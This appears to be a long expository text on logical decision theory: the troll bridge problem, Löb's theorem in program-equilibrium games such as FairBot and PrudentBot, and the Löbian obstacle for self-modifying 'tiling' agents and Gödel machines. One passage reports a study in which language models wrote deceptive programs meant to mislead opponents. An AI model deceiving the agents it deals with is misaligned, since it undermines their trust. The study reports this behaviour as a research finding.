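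It is less clear whether the proof of D is circular in this way. The version that uses Löb's theorem looks circular, since it begins by supposing that D is provable. The version that uses Gödel's theorem instead starts from the crossing and infers the only thing that could have led this agent to cross. That is a good reason to accept D as a prediction about the agent, but it doesn't answer the first commenter, who never doubted the prediction and denies only that it should guide the choice.

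Another objection is that the result depends on a detail of the agent's code. The derivation would fail if the agent crossed by default whenever its search found nothing useful. Demski answers that an agent's good sense shouldn't depend on its default action, and that one could change the troll to punish crossing by default as well.

### The smoking lesion

Decision theorists have long argued about a similar case. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes cancer and also makes people inclined to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. Someone who would enjoy smoking must decide whether to smoke. Under evidential decision theory, as usually applied, she shouldn't, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. Under causal decision theory she should, because abstaining wouldn't remove the lesion.

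Demski thinks the troll bridge has the same structure, with inconsistency in place of the lesion. An inconsistent PA would make the agent cross and the troll act. The agent stays off the bridge because crossing would be a sign that PA is inconsistent. More generally, proof-based agents resemble evidential ones because both evaluate an act by adding it to what they already know and seeing what follows.

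Demski, dissatisfied with how the original smoking lesion case is set up, calls the bridge "the real smoking lesion". One familiar weakness of the original is that a smoker may already have noticed her craving, in which case smoking gives her no further evidence about the lesion. (Eells's diagram for Newcomb's problem works in the same way.) No such observation would help on the bridge, since the link between crossing and inconsistency is a theorem and not a statistical correlation. Isaacs and Levinstein, in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, also look for a better test case. They agree with Lewis that evidential decision theory manages the news, but argue that Newcomb's problem doesn't show this flaw, because functional decision theory gives the same answer there without managing the news.

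### Do shorter proofs give the right counterfactuals?

Eisenstat found the example while looking into a conjecture by Scott Garrabrant. In the simple five-and-ten problem, the correct conditional about taking the 10 has a shorter proof than the spurious one. Garrabrant conjectured that whenever "if A, then B" has a much shorter proof than "if A, then not B", B is what would really happen if A were true.

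*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* refutes this with a game without a troll. Act 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and act 2 pays 5. The agent does act 1 if PA proves that act 1 pays 10, and otherwise does act 2. This is the bridge problem with different numbers, since subtracting 5 from each payoff and doubling the result gives the bridge's payoffs.

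By the argument from Gödel's theorem, PA proves that if the agent does act 1, it gets 0. If PA is consistent, there is no proof in PA, short or long, that the agent would get anything else. The conjecture therefore implies that if the agent had done act 1, it would have got 0 and PA would have been inconsistent. That seems clearly wrong, since PA is consistent and the agent would have got 10 by doing act 1.

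The example also works if the agent searches only for proofs up to some length *n*, so the trouble doesn't depend on comparing a proof with no proof at all. In this version, PA can prove that the agent does act 2 by simulating it step by step. PA therefore also proves "if it does act 1, it gets 10", because the first half is false. Any proof of this statement must be longer than *n*, or the agent would have found it and done act 1. The length of the proof that act 1 leads to 0 grows only with the logarithm of *n*, so for a large *n* that proof is far shorter.

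The post calls the proof "causally backwards" because it goes from the act to the conclusion that the agent's search succeeded, although the search causes the act. In a causal model, replacing the equation for the act prevents such inferences, but logic has no agreed counterpart to this replacement.

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tried to save the conjecture by adding premises. Suppose we assume that PA is consistent and that the agent does act 1. These premises contradict each other, so every conclusion follows from them, but some conclusions have shorter proofs than others. That the agent gets 10 follows directly from the rules, whereas a proof that it gets 0 has to go through Gödel's second theorem. Choosing the conclusion with the shorter proof therefore gives the right answer here. An update to the post reports that Eisenstat found a counterexample to the new version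 too. *Counterfactual Induction* still uses proof length, in a variant of logical induction (a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and revising them as proofs appear). It gives definite answers to questions about impossible worlds, but Eisenstat's examples cast doubt on whether proof length gives the right ones.

Another approach is to specify explicitly what may vary with the agent's action. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that game theory's usual independence assumption can be wrong if the players' policies are functionally related. Its framework includes the possible relations in the description of the problem. In the troll bridge problem, the corresponding assumption would be that PA's consistency doesn't vary with what the agent does. The agent would then get the right counterfactual, but only because someone had supplied that assumption.

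### Replacing proofs with probabilities

An agent that can weigh risks ought to do better. If it thinks the troll will act with probability *q*, and treats *q* as unaffected by its choice, its expected utility from crossing is 10(1 − *q*) − 10*q* = 10 − 20*q*, so it should cross whenever *q* is below one half.

Demski shows that an evidential agent doesn't reason like this. Suppose it gives probability 1 to whatever PA proves and 0 to whatever PA refutes, and chooses by two rules:

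- If its probability for an act is 0, it does that act (a version of the chicken rule).
- Otherwise it does the act with the higher evidential expected utility, and stays off the bridge if there is a tie.

The troll now blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. Suppose PA proves that crossing leads to −10, and the agent crosses anyway. It can't have crossed to maximize expected utility, since it expects −10 from crossing and 0 from the stream. It must have crossed because of the chicken rule, so the troll blows up the bridge, and crossing does lead to −10. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing leads to −10, and the agent is certain of it.

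This result is harder to defend than the proof-based agent's refusal. The agent would refuse to cross however small the loss from the explosion, even if it were only 0.000001. With a loss that small, crossing is worth the risk unless the agent is more than 99.99999 per cent sure that the troll will blow up the bridge. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a similar troll, which acts if the agent crosses without expecting to gain by it, and also finds that the agent refuses whatever its prior beliefs.

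Occasionally crossing at random doesn't help either, because the troll can treat a random crossing as a dumb reason. Demski claims, without giving the proof, that an agent using logical induction may cross safely many times, collecting 10 each time, then notice the Löbian proof and never cross again. An agent that learns only from rewards, without logical reasoning, can keep crossing forever if it starts out optimistic enough.

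A reader objected that a limited reasoner might cross before it found the proof. If □ means "provable in PA", a proof of disaster could exist without affecting the agent's expectations, and the derivation fails. If □ means "the agent will find a proof", the ordinary form of Löb's theorem doesn't apply. Demski's answer relies on Andrew Critch's version of the theorem for proofs of limited length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) shows that this version holds even if checking a proof inside the system takes a number of steps polynomial in the proof's length, where Critch required a linear number. So, as in the five-and-ten problem, limiting the length of proofs helps only if the limit is low enough.

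Probabilities do help with a different Löbian problem. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies agents that need to trust their own later decisions. Löb's theorem prevents this trust if the agent has to prove that its future acts will be good, but not if it only has to expect them to be good. In the troll bridge problem, the probabilistic agent still doesn't cross, because it becomes certain of anything it sees proved.

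### Ignoring a proof

One could therefore let the agent keep some doubt about what it has proved. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski grants that this can block the argument but finds it unprincipled, because the agent would make worse decisions as its reasoning improved. A commenter on the original post suggested that the agent stop thinking before it reaches the proof. But the proof is short, so the agent may find it before having any reason to stop. An agent that stops very early will also have poor estimates of everything else.

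Demski proposes separating what the agent expects on learning that it crosses from what it expects crossing to cause. Evidential decision theory treats these two expectations as one. A proof of D would lower the first to −10 but could leave the second at 10. An agent that chose by the second might then cross even if PA proved D, and for a good reason, so the troll wouldn't act. Line 5 of the derivation therefore fails, and PA no longer proves □D → D. Without that premise, Löb's theorem can't be used to derive D, and the agent crosses and gets 10.

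The commenter who had suggested that the agent stop thinking replied that such an agent ignores conclusive evidence, and might do so elsewhere with worse results. Demski accepts that any solution requires the agent to be willing to disregard a proof. But the agent never has to do so, because if it is willing to, the proof doesn't exist. Experience would also support its estimate of 10 if it had crossed similar bridges safely before.

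*Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency* (2025) warns about the opposite disposition. By Löb's theorem, any policy that can establish "if I accepted this claim, it would be correct" will accept the claim. The agent at the bridge accepts a prediction of disaster in this way, and Demski's proposal works by ensuring that accepting the prediction would no longer make it true.

However, Demski argues that if the two expectations differ in situations the agent really faces, a bookmaker can offer it a set of bets that guarantees a loss. So the expectations must agree in those situations and can differ only within hypothetical reasoning such as line 1. Demski thinks an agent could learn expectations of this kind from experience, but hasn't yet constructed one that does.

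## Two programs that read each other's code

The agent at the troll bridge gives up 10 because Löb's theorem yields a proof against crossing. In a prisoner's dilemma between two computer programs, the same theorem can yield a proof that makes both cooperate. Alice and Sue could not check each other's reasoning, but a program can check another's if it receives the other's source code, which specifies everything the other will do.

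Two players each submit a program. Each program receives the other's code and returns "cooperate" or "defect", and the payoffs are those in Alice and Sue's table. The rules also have to cover programs that never return an answer. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) either excludes such programs or gives them a default act, such as defecting.

Barasz and colleagues report that Binmore discussed a game of this kind in 1987, suggesting that Turing machines representing the players could exchange their Gödel numbers (the codes of their programs) before play. He still regarded cooperation as irrational. But for someone choosing a program, defecting no longer dominates, because the opponent's action can depend on the code it receives.

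### Programs that cooperate only with exact copies

In the 1980s, R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard independently described a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot. It needs access to its own code, which a construction like the diagonal lemma provides.

Two CliqueBots cooperate and earn 2 each. A player who submits any other program against CliqueBot gets at most 1, because CliqueBot defects, so neither player gains by switching. Moshe Tennenholtz, who rediscovered the program in 2004, named such a pair a program equilibrium, meaning a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the players choose programs. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) restates the general result that, in this and other games, program equilibria can achieve any feasible payoffs that give each player more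 than the opponent could limit them to.

However, CliqueBot is fragile, because adding a comment to one copy changes its text and makes the two copies defect against each other. Howard wrote his version in the programming language BASIC, while McAfee wrote his as a formula of recursion theory, so these versions would defect against each other despite following the same rule. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but the programmers of any two cooperating programs would then have to anticipate each other, as LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues point out in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*.

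### FairBot

A more flexible program would respond to what the opponent does, however its code is written. It could run the opponent's code and copy the result, but two such programs would run each other forever. FairBot instead searches for a proof in PA that the opponent cooperates with it. It cooperates if there is one and defects otherwise. If PA is sound, whatever it proves is true, so no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates.

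What two FairBots do against each other is less obvious. Each needs a proof that the other will cooperate, and neither is programmed to go first. A proof that one cooperates would seem to require showing that the other finds a proof that the first cooperates, and so on without end. No finite proof could contain that chain, so one would expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect.

The two FairBots cooperate, as Slepnev first showed in a 2012 draft. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates". PA proves each line below.

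1. □B → A, from the first program's code.
2. □A → B, from the second program's code.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because a proof of both statements yields a proof of each.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B), from lines 1 to 3.
5. A and B, from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

So PA proves B. The first program finds a proof and cooperates, and the second does the same with A. The endless chain never arises, because the proof of Löb's theorem uses a single sentence that refers to its own provability.

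The argument also works for programs that aren't identical. Two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages, and in many cases even if they search for proofs in different formal systems.

The same argument doesn't prove that both defect. FairBot defects when it finds no proof of cooperation, and a proof that both defect doesn't guarantee that there is no proof of cooperation. An inconsistent PA would prove both that they defect and that they cooperate, and the FairBots would then cooperate. To get from "PA proves that both defect" to "both defect", PA would have to rule out its own inconsistency, which it can't do.

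### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, although it could get 3 instead of 2 by defecting. LaVictoire and colleagues count this as a fault and defend their view with an example. Someone with a cold would prefer to stay at home and not infect anyone. The virus could have mutated and put them in hospital, but it didn't. With suitable payoffs, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, yet nobody thinks the patient should cooperate in return by going out and infecting people.

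The example shows that an unconditional cooperator may be something whose interests don't matter to us. If they did matter, the payoffs should already reflect that.

PrudentBot takes advantage of such opponents. It cooperates with a program X only if both of these conditions hold:

- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

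PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. The second condition excludes CooperateBot, which cooperates even with DefectBot.

PA isn't enough for the second condition, for example when the opponent is FairBot. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot only if PA proves that DefectBot cooperates. Since PA proves that DefectBot defects, it could prove that DefectBot cooperates only if it were inconsistent. "FairBot defects against DefectBot" is therefore provably equivalent to "PA is consistent", which a consistent PA can't prove, by Gödel's second theorem. PA+1 proves it immediately. If PrudentBot used PA for both conditions, it would defect against FairBot and, for the same reason, against copies of itself.

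When the second condition uses PA+1, FairBot meets it, and PA can verify this. PrudentBot then cooperates with FairBot if and only if PA proves that FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot. This is the same circular dependence as between two FairBots, and Löb's theorem again implies that both programs cooperate. Two PrudentBots also cooperate with each other.

The table lists the payoff of the program on the left first.

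| | FairBot | PrudentBot | CooperateBot | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **PrudentBot** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **CooperateBot** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **DefectBot** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Against each of these four opponents, PrudentBot does at least as well as any other program in the table, but this doesn't hold for every opponent. FairBot scores 2 and PrudentBot scores 1 against a program that cooperates only when it receives FairBot's exact code. Barasz and colleagues tried several ways of defining an optimal program and met a different obstacle each time.

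PrudentBot provably needs something like its second condition. FairBot and PrudentBot are both modal agents, meaning that their acts depend only on which statements about the opponent's behaviour are provable. A modal agent that considers only how its opponent behaves towards it can't both cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot.

### Limited searches

FairBot as defined so far can't run on a real computer, because it would have to rule out every possible proof before defecting. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) limits each proof to k characters. With a limit of 10 characters, FairBot would defect even against CooperateBot, since no proof that short could show that CooperateBot cooperates. The interesting case is two FairBots with a very large limit.

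Critch reports that neither he nor any of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had asked got this right at first. Most expected the searches to reach the limit and fail. Some predicted cooperation, but for an invalid reason, such as that it would be better for both programs. Critch, Dennis and Russell later put the question to about 100 graduate students and faculty in computer science (*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, 2022). After discussing it in small groups for five minutes, about 95 per cent predicted defection.

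Critch's version of Löb's theorem shows that they were wrong. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, such as "two FairBots with limit k cooperate", and let f(k) be a limit on proof length. Suppose the formal system proves that for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. Then the system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

The theorem requires f(k) to grow fast enough. The argument for p(k) has a fixed part that works for all k and a part that inserts the specific k, which takes about log k characters. The system must also be able to verify such proofs within the limit. If verifying a proof takes a number of characters proportional to its length, f(k) only has to grow faster than any multiple of log k. FairBot's limit is k, which grows much faster than that. Raising the limit from a thousand to a billion characters adds only six digits to the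 number, so the required proof hardly gets longer and fits once the limit is high enough.

Critch also proves a version for two different programs. They cooperate if each would do so after finding a proof that the other cooperates, provided that their limits on proof length are high enough and allow longer proofs when the opponent's program is longer.

Checking every possible text in alphabetical order would still take far too long, because the time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues answer that the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search, so two programs that both try the standard proof first can stop almost immediately. They admit that this works best when the programs follow a common standard, so some of CliqueBot's fragility may return in practice.

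PrudentBot is harder to adapt because its second condition can depend on another program's search failing. For any fixed n, PA can prove that no contradiction has a proof of at most n characters, since there are only finitely many texts to check. But nobody knows whether this fact always has a proof only about n characters long. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* shows that how a limited PrudentBot behaves towards a copy of itself depends on a question of this kind. The two cooperate if the proof PrudentBot needs fits within its limit, and defect otherwise.

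### The mirror image of FairBot

Critch and colleagues compare FairBot with a program they call CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection". CUPOD searches for a proof that the opponent will defect, and cooperates if it finds none. Two CUPODs with a high limit on proof length defect against each other, even though CUPOD seems friendlier than FairBot because it never defects against a program that cooperates. A proof that they defect would make them defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

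Critch and colleagues conjectured that FairBot defects against CUPOD while CUPOD cooperates. The two programs are mirror images, so one would expect them to do opposite things, and FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects. But this was hard to prove because the formal system might not treat "cooperate" and "defect" alike. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* proves the conjecture for a system that does. The system's axioms number the two acts 0 and 1 but don't specify which is which. Swapping the two names throughout a proof therefore gives another proof of the same length, so FairBot's search succeeds exactly if CUPOD's does. If both succeeded, FairBot would cooperate and CUPOD would defect, which is impossible. Both searches therefore fail, so FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates, receiving a payoff of 0.

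Critch and colleagues describe another program, which defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the opponent defects". They set an easy exercise to show that this program cooperates with CooperateBot. The 2026 work proves that it defects against every program once its limit is high enough. If there is a short proof that the program defects, then "if I cooperate, the opponent defects" also has a short proof, because its first half is false. The program finds this proof and defects. Löb's theorem then implies that the program does defect. The program wrongly treats a material conditional as a fact about what its cooperation would lead to, as the agent in the five-and-ten problem does.

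By contrast, a program that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, the opponent cooperates" is safe. When it finds such a proof, it cooperates, so if the proof system is sound, the opponent cooperates too. This program cooperates with copies of itself and with FairBot.

### Programs that run each other

Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that doesn't use proofs. With a small fixed probability ε, it cooperates without looking at the opponent. Otherwise it passes its own code to the opponent's program, runs that program, and copies the result.

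If two such programs meet, the first may run the second, which may run the first again, and so on. But at every step, the program cooperates outright with probability ε. When one does, the chain ends and every earlier program in it copies that cooperation. If ε is 5 per cent, a chain has 20 runs on average, and the probability that it exceeds 100 runs is about 0.6 per cent.

The drawback is that the program sometimes cooperates with an opponent that defects. DefectBot gets 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 2ε. If ε is 5 per cent, the average is 1.10, while a cooperative opponent gets 2. Defecting against the program therefore yields less on average than cooperating as long as ε is below one half.

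Oesterheld argued that his method needs less computation than a search for proofs and works against code that is hard to analyse. But *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* describes a difficulty with three players. If each program runs both of the others with probability 1 − ε, each run starts an average of 2 − 2ε new runs. This is nearly two when ε is small, so the number of runs can grow without end.

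Oesterheld's program can cooperate with a FairBot that has a high enough limit. Oesterheld's program either cooperates outright or copies FairBot, so if FairBot provably cooperates in this match, Oesterheld's program provably does too. In that case, FairBot finds the proof that Oesterheld's program cooperates, and cooperates itself. By Löb's theorem again, it follows that both provably cooperate.

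### What causes the cooperation

Critch imagines two FairBots running on computers in separate rooms and printing their answers at the same time. Neither printed answer causes the other. If a fault made one printer print "defect", the other would still print "cooperate", and the player with the faulty printer would get 3 instead of 2. Critch denies that this shows FairBot should have defected, because no program can be written to defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates. He sees the case as a challenge to causal decision theory, similar to Newcomb's problem.

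The printer fault changes the answer but not the code. A program that defects without any fault must have different code, and the other FairBot would have received that code, failed to find a proof and defected. A player who submits a defecting program therefore causes the other program to defect. If Alice expects Sue to submit FairBot, causal decision theory recommends that Alice submit FairBot too, because it would get her 2 and DefectBot would get her only 1. The theory conflicts with FairBot only if we treat the running program as choosing its answer after the opponent has already received its code.

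Spohn's account of Newcomb's problem required an early decision that causes both the prediction and the act. A program's code causes both, because it determines what the program does and the other program reads it to make a prediction.

Without running either program, an outside analyst can derive from their code that both FairBots cooperate. When each program runs, its search causes it to cooperate by finding a proof that the other will cooperate. The proof depends only on the code, not on the other program's act, so one computer could finish before the other has started.

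Gödel's theorems don't prevent FairBot from learning its own choice here. PA proves that both programs cooperate, so FairBot could find a proof of its own cooperation before it acts. When FairBot faces DefectBot, however, PA can't prove that FairBot will defect, because that would amount to proving PA's consistency. (PA can prove what a FairBot with a limited search does, as it can for the agent with a limited search in the five-and-ten problem.)

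### How much of the code a program has to see

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* also considers programs that have only partial information about each other. Suppose each player can always make their program do something else without changing what the opponent observes. The paper proves that the game then has the same pure equilibrium outcomes as the game without programs, so both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma. This fits the causal explanation, because a change the other program can't detect doesn't cause it to act differently.

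Two programs that can read each other's code won't necessarily cooperate. If both players submit DefectBot, they are in equilibrium, because neither gains by switching alone. The paper's simulations used populations of eight kinds of program, including FairBot, CUPOD, CooperateBot and DefectBot, and programs with above-average payoffs became more common over time. Every population ended in full cooperation, assuming that certain proofs about failed searches don't fit within the limit. When those proofs were assumed to fit, about 96 per cent of populations did.

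When programs had only partial information about each other, cooperation appeared abruptly as that information increased. In one series, a program cooperated only if it was at least 80 per cent sure that its opponent was one it would cooperate with under full information. When the programs' information removed 47 per cent of the uncertainty about which program they faced, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48 per cent, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required certainty cooperated only when they had full information. The exact thresholds depend on the eight programs and on how the experiment measured similarity between them.

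Language models can also write the programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had models play such games in pairs and in evolving populations, and tested how well they could predict what a program would do. The strategies that emerged included cooperative ones, deceptive ones, and ones that aimed only at maximising payoff. A deceptive program can mislead a reader who judges code by its appearance, but if FairBot's formal system is sound, the program can't get FairBot to cooperate while it defects. An honest program may fail to get FairBot's cooperation if its code is so tangled that the proof doesn't fit within the limit.

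## An agent that asks whether it can trust its own reasoning

FairBot acts only on proofs that it has found itself. An agent that hands its decisions over to another program has to rely on proofs it hasn't seen. That is hard to justify even when the other program is a later version of the agent.

Suppose a program controls the gates of a dam. It reasons in a formal system S, which consists of PA and some axioms describing the river and the gates, and it moves a gate only after proving in S that the move is safe. Its engineers offer to replace it with a faster version that uses the same system and does whatever it proves safe. The present program applies its usual standard to this offer, so it looks for a proof that the new version will do only safe things. Write Safe(a) for "act a is safe". The new version does a only if S proves Safe(a), so the present program can approve it if S proves

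□Safe(a) → Safe(a)

for every act a that the new version might do.

By Löb's theorem, S proves this conditional only if it proves Safe(a). If S proved the conditional for every act, it would therefore prove every act safe, including opening all the gates at once during a flood. Suppose the axioms about the river imply that this would drown the town, and so isn't safe. S would then be inconsistent, so a consistent S can't prove the conditional for every act. For the act that drowns the town, Gödel's second theorem is enough to show that S can't prove the conditional. S proves ¬Safe(a), so if it also proved the conditional, it would prove ¬□Safe(a), and a consistent S can't prove that any sentence is unprovable in S.

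This difficulty is known as the Löbian obstacle. It doesn't affect proofs that the present program can inspect. If the new version printed a proof that closing one gate is safe, the present program could check each line and accept the conclusion. But the new version is useful because it will find proofs that the present program hasn't found, so checking them all in advance would defeat the purpose of building it.

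An engineer who accepts that S is sound can infer that the new version would do only safe things. But the program never finds the proof it needs, so it refuses the offer, even though accepting would have given the dam faster and equally safe control. If the program's search has a limit, S can prove that the program will refuse. The program can therefore know what it will choose, but the obstacle leaves it without a reason to choose differently.

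The program relies on S being sound whenever it moves a gate, but that reliance isn't an axiom it can use in the proof it needs before approving a replacement. The engineers could add a special rule for approving any replacement that acts only on proofs in S. Like CliqueBot's test for identical code, the rule would exclude a replacement that used a slightly better system. It would also exempt the replacement from the standard that the program applies to everything else. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies agents without such an exemption, which treat their future versions as an ordinary part of the environment.

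### Smullyan's reasoners

In the 1980s the logician Raymond Smullyan applied Löb's theorem to believers. In his version, a reasoner of a certain kind who believes "if I believe P, then P" comes to believe P. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) quotes his remark that there is "a complete parallelism" between logicians who believe propositions and systems that prove them.

Smullyan liked to set his puzzles on an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose Ann goes there for a cure that, she thinks, works for anyone who believes it will work. That gives her no reason yet to believe it will. Then a native tells her, "If you ever believe that I'm a knight, the cure will work." She reasons as follows:

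1. Suppose I come to believe that he is a knight.
2. Then I'll believe what he told me, and I'll also believe that I believe he is a knight.
3. So I'll believe that the cure will work.
4. Then it will work, because it works for anyone who believes in it.
5. So if I ever believe that he is a knight, the cure will work. That is what he said, so he is a knight.
6. Now I believe that he is a knight, so the cure will work.

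Ann's belief is a causal consequence of her modelling, and if she is right about the cure, her belief makes it work. But the same reasoning works without any such influence. Suppose she believes "if I believe my horse will win, it will" only because she considers herself a good judge of horses. If a native tells her "If you ever believe that I'm a knight, your horse will win", the same steps lead her to expect a win, even though her belief doesn't affect how the horse runs.

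Smullyan calls a reasoner modest if she believes "if I believe P, then P" only when she believes P. Löb's theorem implies that every reasoner who meets its assumptions is modest. The counterpart of Gödel's second theorem is that such a reasoner can't believe she is consistent without believing a contradiction.

A reasoner can become inconsistent by trusting her own introspection. Smullyan calls a reasoner stable if, whenever she believes that she believes something, she does believe it. Suppose Ann is stable and believes that she is. Then for every P, she believes "if I believe that I believe P, then I believe P". By Löb's theorem, applied to "I believe P", she comes to believe that she believes P. Because she is stable, she believes P. The argument works for any P, so she believes everything.

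### What the argument assumes about a believer

Ahrenbach lists four assumptions behind the theorem. PA satisfies all four, by the diagonal lemma and the three provability conditions, but people do not.

| Assumption | People |
|---|---|
| There is a sentence L equivalent to "if I believe L, then P". | They can understand such sentences, and the native's remark supplies one. |
| The reasoner believes every theorem of the logic. | Nobody does. |
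| If she believes A and "if A then B", she believes B. | They often miss consequences, especially of long arguments. |
| If she believes P, she believes that she believes P. | They have beliefs they have never considered. |

The third and fourth rows recall Watson, who couldn't solve Moriarty's puzzle in time, and Spohn's polar bears. So the theorem doesn't apply to people in general. But someone who misses many consequences of her beliefs can still follow Ann's six steps in a minute. A stronger reason the argument doesn't affect people is that they don't accept its premise. They usually think that most of their beliefs are true, whereas the argument requires the full conditional, "if I believe P, then P".

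### Trusting only weaker systems

The best-known work on the obstacle is *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a 2013 paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff. Its publisher, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a "tiling" agent as one that approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, including in their goals, so the design repeats from one generation to the next.

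Löb's theorem prevents S from trusting itself, but a stronger system can trust S. Let S₀ be S, and let S₁ be S₀ plus the axiom "if S₀ proves P, then P" for every sentence P. S₂ adds the same axioms about S₁, and so on. If S₀ is sound, so are all the others. A dam program that reasons in S₁ can approve a replacement that reasons in S₀, because S₁ proves that whatever S₀ proves safe is safe.

But the replacement is weaker. A program that starts with S₁₀₀ can have at most a hundred generations of successors in this series, and the last of them, using S₀, can't approve another. One could combine all these systems into S_ω, which can trust every one of them, but the first replacement has to use some particular Sₙ, and after that only n generations remain. Logicians can extend the series past S_ω by numbering the systems with infinite ordinals, but every descending sequence of ordinals is finite,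 so the program still runs out of successors.

The agent loses some of its ability to prove things each time it improves itself, even if the improvement is only a faster processor. This loss is unrelated to how reliable the replacement is. An engineer who trusts all the systems in the series would have no reason to prefer a weaker one.

### An infinite chain and the procrastination paradox

Herreshoff found an infinite chain of systems W₀, W₁, W₂, …, each of which trusts the next. The trust depends on a condition that PA can check for any particular number. Wₙ consists of PA and, for every sentence P, an axiom to the effect that if no number up to n codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF (the standard axioms of set theory) and Wₙ₊₁ proves P, then P is true.

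If ZF is consistent, PA can prove the condition for each n by checking finitely many numbers, so each system trusts the next. The W systems are also consistent, because a consistent ZF can't prove its own consistency, by Gödel's second theorem. If ZF had a contradiction, the condition would fail from some number on, the chain of trust would end there, and every system before that point would be sound.

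However, the systems all prove that ZF is inconsistent. Suppose PA proves that they all do. Then each Wₙ proves that Wₙ₊₁ proves ZF inconsistent. By its own axiom, Wₙ can conclude that either ZF has a contradiction with a code up to n or ZF is inconsistent, and in both cases ZF is inconsistent. So if PA proves that all the systems prove ZF inconsistent, they all do. PA can carry out this argument, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that all the systems prove ZF inconsistent. If ZF is consistent, every agent in the chain has a false belief.

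That false belief can affect what the agents do. Suppose an agent needs to press a button at some point, and at each step it leaves the job to its successor if it can prove that the button will be pressed later. It reasons that its successor will either press the button or leave it because of a proof that some later version will press it. The agent trusts its successor's proofs, so it concludes that the button will be pressed either way and doesn't press it now. Every successor reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses it. This is the procrastination paradox. Fallenstein and Soares present it as one of two ways in which simple approaches fail. The other is the Löbian obstacle, which stops an agent from approving even obviously safe changes.

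An outside analyst can derive from the agents' design that the button is never pressed. Each agent proves through its modelling that a later agent will press it. Pressing it at any step would cause the task to be done, and only that proof prevents an agent from doing so.

A different infinite chain might avoid false beliefs, but logicians have ruled out some chains of this kind. They proved that, among extensions of one standard theory of numbers and sets of numbers, there is no infinite sequence of sound systems in which each proves the next one sound. Here, a system is "sound" if every statement it proves in a certain broad class is true.

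### One system for every generation

Benja Fallenstein suggested a system that every generation can share. It contains a symbol κ for a whole number whose value the axioms don't specify. If κ is above zero and the system proves a statement about κ, the added axioms let the agent conclude that the statement is true of κ − 1.

Suppose the dam program is trying to prove that nothing will go wrong in the next κ steps. Its replacement, which starts one step later, will act only if it can prove that nothing will go wrong in the κ steps from then on. The present program may trust this proof for κ − 1 steps, which together with its own safe step covers all κ. The replacement can approve its own replacement by the same argument and with the same axioms, so the axioms don't get weaker with each replacement.

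These axioms are true whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, they never apply. If they are true when κ is 5, everything the system proves is true when κ is 5, so the axioms are also true when κ is 6, and so on for every larger number. An outside analyst can therefore conclude that nothing will ever go wrong, but the program can't, because it has to prove its claims about a single unspecified κ and can't combine them into a claim about all numbers.

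The same restriction prevents the agent with the button from procrastinating. Its goal is now to have the button pressed within κ steps. The agent cannot prove that κ is not 0, in which case the button must be pressed now, so it cannot prove that leaving the job to its successor would achieve the goal.

*Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) extends related work by showing that certain proof-based agents can approve successors like themselves in environments that have a particular causal structure and about which the agents can prove some basic facts. The 2013 paper covered partly unknown deterministic environments and, very crudely, agents that maximise expected utility. According to MIRI, it left open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should decide whether to change itself. Demski and colleagues continued this work in 2025.

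### Gödel machines

A decade before the tiling paper, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine, a program that may change any part of itself, including the part that looks for proofs. It runs an initial program alongside a proof searcher, and it rewrites itself only if the searcher first proves that rewriting now is better than keeping its current code and continuing to search. The comparison uses a formal utility function that takes into account computing time and expected future success.

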